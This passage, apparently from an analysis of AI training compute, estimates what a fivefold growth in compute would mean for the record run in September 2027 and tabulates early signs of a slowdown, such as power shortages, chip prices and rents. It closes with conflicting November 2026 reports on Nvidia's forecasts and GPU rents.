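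If training compute grew fivefold, the record in September 2027 would be 4.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Even the best estimates can be wrong by a factor of three, so only a record below about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP would be strong evidence of a slowdown. A larger run could also exist without a published estimate.

Other signs can appear earlier and help identify the cause:

| Sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Hyperion is far below 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028 | Slow construction or too little power |
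| New chips rise in price as fast as they rise in speed | Expensive memory, scarce packaging or high margins |
| Nvidia cuts its supply commitments or growth forecast | Weaker spending |
| Rents fall while new servers remain unsold | Weaker demand, or customers without the money or buildings to use the chips |
| Utilization falls as developers add chips, with few failures and a good layout | Data movement |
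| Developers have idle chips but do not use them to enlarge their runs | Batch size, or better uses for the chips |

Reports on spending conflicted in November 2026. On November 17, Nvidia raised its growth forecast and said that rents were rising for every generation of its GPUs, according to 东方财富网. Less than two weeks later, The Information reported unsold servers and falling rents.
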